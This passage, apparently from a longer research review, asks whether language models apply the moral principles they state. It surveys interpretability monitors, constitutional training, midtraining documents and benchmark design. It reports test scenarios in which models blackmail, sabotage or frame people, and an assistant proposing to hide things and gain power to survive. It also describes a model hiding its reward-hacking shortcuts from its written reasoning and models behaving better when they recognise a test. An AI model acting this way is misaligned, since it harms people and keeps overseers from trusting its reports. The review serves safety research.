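Editing the activations is the obvious way to answer the objection, but the results can mislead. An edit may fail because the model has the same information in several places or because later layers undo the change. It may also succeed only because it was strong enough to put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues needed quite high strengths to get interesting effects in their experiments on why models make up facts. Comparing each edit with a random one of the same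 size therefore helps, but Basu and colleagues could not do this at their highest strength because they ran out of computing time.

Newer methods look for information that affects what the model does next. A preliminary note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether editing the feature will steer behaviour. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to read the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Because it is based on effects, the lens is more relevant to whether the model uses a concept than a probe that only has to match labels. But an average over many texts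 can't prove that a concept made the difference in a particular case.

Other tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description has probably preserved much of the information. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so the researchers check important findings by other methods.

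The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail the engineer and gave an ethical reason. Its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but one of the tool's descriptions of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The ethical reason may still be true, since a model could refuse for that reason and also suspect a test. To find out whether the ethical reason was enough, researchers would have to remove the suspicion and see whether the model still refused.

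*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Some of the model's good conduct therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. Most of it remained after the subtraction, though this may have removed only part of the awareness.

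These methods are still far from showing that a principle such as honesty governs a model's verdicts in general, and the leading teams have turned to more immediate problems. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that they were moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team was shifting from seeking a full account of models' mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

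Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how the model reaches its answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

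Another reason is to investigate incidents in which models did something they shouldn't have, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up a forbidden action. Investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted. They can look for a few likely causes and edit each one to see whether the behaviour changes, which is much easier than finding out which rule the model follows in every case.

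## Whether teaching a model a principle changes its behaviour in cases

Researchers can train a model on a principle and see whether its answers to cases change. To tell whether the principle caused a change, they need to compare the model with one that had the same training without the principle. They also need test cases unlike the training examples, because a model that has practised on nearly identical cases may answer correctly without using the principle.

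### How training from a written text works

In 2022 Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles, a job that people had done before. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, used a version with five steps:

1. People or a language model write a large number of questions that might bring out a bad tendency, such as a stated desire for power.
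2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. Another model, the judge, reads the question, both answers and one principle, and gives a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The researchers train a *preference model* on these judgments, so that it can score any answer.
5. They train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other continuations of the text. A's share is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The preference model gives the answers separate scores, *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, and training adjusts it until

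1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

is close to 0.75, which happens when A scores about 1.1 higher than B.

Only the judge reads the principle. The assistant gets questions and rewards, so it learns from particular cases, as Mill thought people do. If its behaviour improves, the judge has probably applied the principle well and the assistant has generalised from the judgments. The assistant can do this without being able to state the principle.

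In another version, a model uses the written text to criticise and rewrite an answer, and the developer trains the assistant on the rewritten answer.

### The good of humanity or a list of rules

Kundu and colleagues tested whether "do what's best for humanity" could replace a list of specific rules. They compared two judges. One used principles written for five tendencies: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, insistence on its own identity, and a taste for risk. The other used nine wordings of the question "Which answer is better for humanity?" In the most closely controlled comparison, the questions and answers were identical and only the principles differed.

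For some tendencies, the general principle worked almost as well as the specific ones. It did worst on self-identity, where the preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that self-identity has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. The general principle also seemed to work only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, the largest size they tried.

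Training on the general principle did generalise to ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic or illegal advice. A preference model trained with the principle on a wider range of questions detected these answers better than one trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, although its training did not target them.

The training also changed the assistants' answers. Kundu and colleagues asked assistants what they would do if others might take away something essential for their survival. An assistant trained on an older constitution suggested hiding the thing and building its own power. One trained on the general principle, along with examples of helpfulness, replied that it wouldn't deceive anyone just to survive. An assistant trained on the principle without those examples was evasive and told people to consult trusted experts.

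Most of these tests measure what a model says about itself, as the researchers acknowledge. A typical question is whether it would say that it should shape politics and the economy to suit its own goals. The assistants trained on the general principle answered "no" to nearly all such questions, including whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants. They had apparently learned to disclaim opinions in general, so it is hard to tell from their answers what they would do with power.

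In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in 2024, a model receives a safety policy together with a request and reasons about the policy before answering. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. The model therefore practises recognition, the step of recalling the relevant rule when nobody has mentioned it. But it learns from worked cases as well as from the policy, so its later success doesn't show how much the policy alone would have changed its behaviour.

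### Examples with and without reasons

According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Anthropic's earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles, while the new one also explains the reasons for them. Anthropic expects these explanations to make good values more likely to develop in training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea using fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of attempts, averaged over the three scenarios.

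They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers by instructing the assistant to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but now usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

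In a third set of examples, the assistant faced no temptation itself but advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the tests, and it produced the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Advising a person in a chat is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone while working through a company's emails, so this result is much better evidence that the model had learned something general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

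Much depended on the last step in writing the advice, in which a model reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the assistant's answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. The written principles may have made the difference, but any careful second draft might have helped. The researchers could have checked by having the model rewrite the answers without the constitution.

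*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares models to judges, who start from statutes and then look to precedents, the earlier decisions that show how the rules apply. When several rules fit the same precedents, a judge has to choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Judges also give reasons for their decisions that guide later judges. The first 10,000 examples were like decisions without reasons. A model could have learned from them that blackmail is wrong, or merely that it should ignore compromising emails, and an explanation narrows down which lesson is intended.

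### Documents that describe the rules

Developers can also train a model on documents about the principles, written as articles or stories, before it learns to act as an assistant. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were designed around blackmail. The experiment didn't test stated principles alone, because stories also show characters making decisions. Adding the stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

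A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to do better on the blackmail test. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, and training on more documents could improve both memory and conduct. A good memory of the text may therefore not be a reliable sign of good conduct in models trained in other ways. The researchers also got different answers when they asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", even from Claude Opus 4.5. The first question may partly test what the model has read about Claude.

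In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found much more fragile effects. They invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter. For example, under the Charter a crew that has made three voyages in a week isn't eligible for another, and the eligible crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority. The Charter never mentions cost. They trained other models on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

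All these models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the lowest price selected the same crew. The examples fitted both rules, just as the exercises up to 1000 done by Wittgenstein's pupil fitted two different functions. In new cases where the two rules selected different crews, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about prices chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents therefore affected how the models generalised from the same examples.

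Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that went against what the model had read. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. The other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Yet in conversation, the two Charter models discussed the Charter correctly at about the same rate, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A tester who asked only about their principles probably couldn't have told which model followed the Charter in 90% of cases and which in 13%.

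The 2% of examples probably had such a large effect because they were the only ones that showed which rule to follow, and all of them favoured the cheapest crew. A new employee who read the company's charter and then saw the manager ignore it in all 164 informative cases might also start choosing the cheapest crew. In a second experiment, 10% of the examples favoured each rule and 80% fitted both. Training on this mix also weakened what the models had learned from the documents, but less one-sidedly.

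Training differs from law here because nothing guarantees that the documents will take priority over the examples. A court can reject an earlier decision as mistaken because it conflicts with a statute, which has authority over precedents. In training, the documents and the examples both adjust the same network.

Baines and colleagues also came close to testing principles alone. They divided the Charter into seven clauses and trained models on examples of compliance with five. Even models that had never read about the Charter learned these five fully from the examples. For the other two clauses, reading the documents about the Charter raised performance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

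Even those documents included worked examples of the two clauses. When the researchers replaced the examples with descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. In another experiment, they invented a version of the programming language Python with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Training on examples of four of the rules made models follow the other four less often than they had after reading the documents.

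A model can bring up a rule at the right moment and still not follow it. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that wrote out its reasoning. The model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter, used them to rule out some crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten the remaining rules or ignored them.

Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments once per condition, in a simple invented world, and they expect that the leading companies have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. However, a principle survives more easily when later training supports it. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas the tasks in Baines and colleagues' experiment rewarded choices that fitted both rules.

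In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Baines and colleagues report that the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason. They also report that, in most of their settings, documents about badly behaved AI systems helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from making the topic more prominent, not from the content of any principle.

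### From cases to a rule

Training on cases can also generalise widely when the cases are varied. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations designed to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training.

Models can sometimes state the rule behind such cases without being trained on a statement of it. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The models could then name the city as Paris, although no single distance was enough to identify it. Models trained on pairs of numerical inputs and outputs from a function could sometimes write a definition of the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with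 more complicated rules.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to take the riskier of two options in economic choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When they asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold. This self-description came from the same training as the behaviour, so it was some evidence of how the model would choose.

The Charter model that chose the cheapest crew had learned from documents to endorse the Charter and from examples to save money, and the examples did little to change what it endorsed. Knowing whether a model learned a principle from a text or worked it out from cases therefore helps us judge how well its endorsement predicts its behaviour.

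### Training the words without the conduct

Developers can also change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. The scoring took account of the model's written reasoning, which put pressure on the model to stop mentioning in its reasoning the shortcuts it used to get a high score without doing the task properly.

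Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that during training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is a fall in the use of certain words, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but someone judging by the words in its reasoning would have thought it was taking far fewer.

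In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally put similar pressure on its models' reasoning ("CoT" means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Google's policy, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

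Endorsement is a less useful measure of a model's values if developers have also trained the model to endorse them. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, a model was trained on documents about the constitution and then on answering questions about its own values in line with it. If that model says it agrees with the constitution, it is giving an answer it was trained to give, so a tester would learn more from how it handles a case it has never seen.

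## How much a stated principle tells us about the cases

A statement is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model applies a principle well, say by reaching the right verdict in at least nine cases out of ten, and let *E* be the observation that it states the principle correctly. The *likelihood ratio* is

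LR = *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*).

To update on the statement, multiply the odds of *H* by this ratio.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99% of the models that apply a principle well can state it, and so can 93% of those that apply it badly. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.93, or about 1.06. Someone who was 60% confident that a model applies the principle well (odds of 1.5 to 1) should be about 61.5% confident (odds of about 1.6 to 1) after hearing the model state it.

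They would learn much more from a model's failure to state the principle, but nearly every model can state it. Only 1% of the good models and 7% of the bad ones fail, so a failure would cut the odds that a model is good by a factor of seven and lower their confidence to about 18%.

One can reach a similar result without inventing the two percentages. By Bayes' theorem,

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E*) ≤ *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*).

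In the potemkin study, models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. At that rate, a correct definition can raise 60% confidence that a model will apply a concept correctly to at most 0.6/0.942, or about 64%, regardless of which models misapply which concepts. The increase is small because models almost always give a correct definition.

In some other populations, being able to state a rule is strong evidence of being able to apply it. Imagine a card game with no written rules, which people learn by playing. Someone who can say exactly when a trick counts double has probably worked it out from many hands. If 99% of good players can state the rule but only 10% of bad players can, a good player is 9.9 times as likely to be able to state it, and hearing someone do so raises our confidence that they play well from 60% to about 94%. Language models have been trained on the written rules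 of almost everything, so a model's stating a rule is much weaker evidence that it can apply it.

Descartes thought that only a being with reason could use words appropriately in an endless variety of situations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that until recently machines gave people little reason to doubt the connection between fluent language and thought. In terms of the ratio, fluent speech was good evidence of understanding because almost nothing without understanding could produce it.

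### Asking for more than the rule

A tester can learn more from a model's statement by asking about exceptions and boundaries, which models that misapply the principle usually get wrong. The tester could ask which payments a reviewer need not mention, and why a film star's fee differs from a physician's share in the company, rather than ask for the disclosure rule itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the models that apply the rule well answer correctly, compared with 45% of those that don't. The ratio is 2, so a correct answer raises the tester's confidence that a model applies the rule well from 60% to 75%.

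A second question with the same ratio would raise it to about 86%, but only if the two answers are independent among the good models and among the bad ones. They often won't be, because a model that has read the FTC's guides can answer both questions from memory. The tester should therefore make up new boundary cases.

Asking the model to restate the principle in other words adds little evidence about whether it applies the principle correctly, because a model that misapplies the principle can usually rephrase it too. Restatement does help to show that the endorsement is stable and not just agreement with the user. If the model stops endorsing the principle when the wording changes, the tester has good reason for doubt.

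The most demanding thing to ask of a model is to predict its own answers in particular cases. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure. In one evaluation, the models answered questions on many school and university subjects, and a user then disputed their correct answers. They measured how often each model gave in on each subject, and asked it to predict these rates.

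The correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they were given the exact questions. But it was 0.28 when the researchers asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. The predictions therefore seemed to reflect some information about AI assistants in general, but very little about the particular model making them.

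Averaging the other models' predictions about themselves gave a still better correlation, 0.35, though averages have an advantage because individual errors partly cancel. A fairer comparison uses each model's predictions separately, and these had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's. Some of the low scores come from models that gave the same answer for every subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, and a constant prediction scores zero. That is a reasonable way to score a test of self-knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish models that don't know how they behave from models that flatly deny it. Denial seems to be part of the problem, since on harmful behaviours the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

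Older evidence on rules supports the same conclusion. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rudolf Laine and colleagues in which two decision rules fitted a situation equally well and models had to predict which one they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance. This resembles asking Wittgenstein's pupil whether he will write 1002 or 1004 after 1000. The question would be very useful if models could answer it.

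### Explanations that predict the next answer

Models do better when they explain an answer they have just given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar question, in which one or two facts were different. They did this once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

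gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so the explanations were clearly useful.

They helped least on moral questions. The average gain was 43% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6% for dilemmas about a self-driving car. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so a rule of sparing the women fits both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

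Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the leading models in each family, the average gain was 30% to 36% from their own explanations and 28% to 33% from the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but most of the benefit came from having any sensible reason for the answer. In that respect their results are fairly close to Blandfort and Pawar's.

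The benefit may also depend on how orderly the questions are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a similar test on odd behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. Two Qwen models' explanations did not help anyone predict how the models would respond if the prompt changed. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

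### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

GPT-5.2's first answer about the car would have passed any test that checked only whether its verdict and reason were acceptable. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Competence requires acceptable answers to rest on the right reasons, and they worry that a model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem" and explains that the design of language models doesn't guarantee that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning in it.

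Kilov and colleagues give an analogy from arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would sometimes reply that division always makes numbers smaller, because many people believe it, even though dividing 8 by ½ gives 16. The system would not be competent at mathematics, despite predicting people's answers perfectly.

Linguists and psychologists use the words "competence" and "performance" for almost the opposite warning, that a poor performance can hide competence. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished between a person's underlying competence in a language and their performance on a given occasion, which tiredness or distraction can spoil. Van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. A model may fail a test because it cannot produce the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that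 it has the ability. Testers therefore need to avoid inferring competence from a good answer alone, or a lack of it from a bad one.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid volunteers. Although 33 had the model justify its verdict, none investigated whether the verdict was based on that justification. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

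In all but one of the papers, the researchers had also picked out the morally relevant facts beforehand. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They are right that such tests don't show whether a model can recognise the relevant facts itself, though the figure is rhetorical and weighing facts that someone else has selected can still be hard. They describe the 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, which included vignettes without the loaded words, as one step towards a better test.

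Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, have a different complaint, which is that researchers test values and then draw conclusions about norms. They define the two problems formally. The *value problem* is to predict, for a moral question *q* and a population π, the distribution of people's judgements,

*P*(*j* | *q*, π).

In the *norm problem*, a model is given a question *q* and a moral theory *T*. It must produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the relevant features of *q*. A model can do this without matching public opinion, since it may argue from a theory that most people reject. It can also match public opinion without giving a valid argument.

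We cannot tell what a model will conclude just from knowing that it cares about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Both would score high on a questionnaire about care. Kierans and colleagues criticise a 2025 benchmark by Junfeng Jiao and colleagues that defined moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scored models on which broad values their answers reflected.

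The criticism is sound, but their own definition would not completely solve the problem. On Ross's theory no formula ranks the duties, so in a hard case there may be no valid derivation. A model could also produce a valid *r* that had nothing to do with how it reached *j*. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes challenging each step of the model's argument, on the theory that an imitation will break down under questioning. Some imitations will, but the training text is also full of objections and replies, so a model may defend a step as fluently as it stated it. Changing the case is a better check, because the model then has to give a different verdict rather than only further argument.

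### What a test of application needs

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found widespread weaknesses in *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. A valid test of whether a model applies a principle it endorses has to meet several conditions, which the disclosure rule can illustrate.

Both halves of the test must be about the same principle. The model should state the rule on financial interests, and that rule should settle the cases. The questionnaire and vignettes that Nunes and colleagues used don't meet this condition.

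The cases should not hint at the rule, but the tester should also run a version that does. Comparing the results separates failures to recognize that the rule applies from other failures.

Each case that falls under the rule needs a near miss that doesn't. The physician who owns part of the company should disclose that, but need not disclose an ordinary fee. Pairs like this catch a model that discloses out of habit, provided the scoring counts both kinds of error. A simple score is

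share of required disclosures made − share of unnecessary disclosures added.

A model that always adds a disclosure scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that decides by tossing a coin also scores 0 on average. The score therefore corrects for guessing, whatever the mix of cases.

Some changes to a case should not affect the moral judgement about it. Haas and colleagues observe that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgement.

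*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* reports a more recent experiment with nine leading models as agents. In one scenario, a chemical leak is developing and the agent must decide whether to intervene without its manager's approval. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. In the most extreme case, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. This was the largest difference among many comparisons, so we can infer little from it about the typical effect. But in that case, a tester who used only one wording could have reported that the model almost always took the action or that it almost never did.

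People should take the same test as the model, with the same instructions. Zhu and Lazar point out that in moral analysis, without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a model that satisfies 60% of an expert's criteria does better or worse than a person would. The comparison must also be fair, and van Duijn and colleagues note that people often get practice trials while models get none.

The tester should decide how to score the answers before seeing them. In the clinical study of hazard detection, the model's measured sensitivity depended heavily on which phrases the researchers accepted. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims on one set of data and checked them on another. In the first set, models seemed more accurate about themselves than about other models on two evaluations. This advantage did not appear in the second set. Without the second check, Blandfort and Pawar might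 have published a false discovery.

Estimating the likelihood ratio also requires enough models that can't state the principle. In the potemkin study, only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, so even complete results for those concepts would have given a very rough estimate. Testers could use obscure or invented rules that only some models have learned, but the results might not apply to honesty or fairness, which every model can discuss at length.

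### Whether reliable verdicts are enough

Many people who use these models would say that this standard is too demanding, because it hardly matters where verdicts come from if they are good. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the leading models give more sensible answers to moral problems than most people would. It also treats the models' success in deciding which requests from millions of users to answer as evidence of real ability in normative reasoning.

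The scale is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody checks most of those answers. People's satisfaction with them is also a weak check. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column, but he does not attribute moral competence to current models.

Still, the practical view is right for tasks on which someone has properly tested the model. Suppose the editor runs a model on 200 randomly chosen past reviews and it handles every one correctly. If its true error rate were 1.5%, it would have had only about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.985<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.05). The editor can reasonably use the model on more reviews of the same kind without knowing why it gets them right or asking whether it endorses the disclosure rule.

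The reasons start to matter when the cases change. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, since a model that responds to the relevant considerations should also do so in cases nobody has tried. If the editor's magazine starts publishing videos by people who receive free holidays from hotels, the 200 reviews are no longer a random sample of the work. The editor then has to test the model on some videos, or have another reason to think it was responding to the financial interest rather than something else the old reviews had in common.
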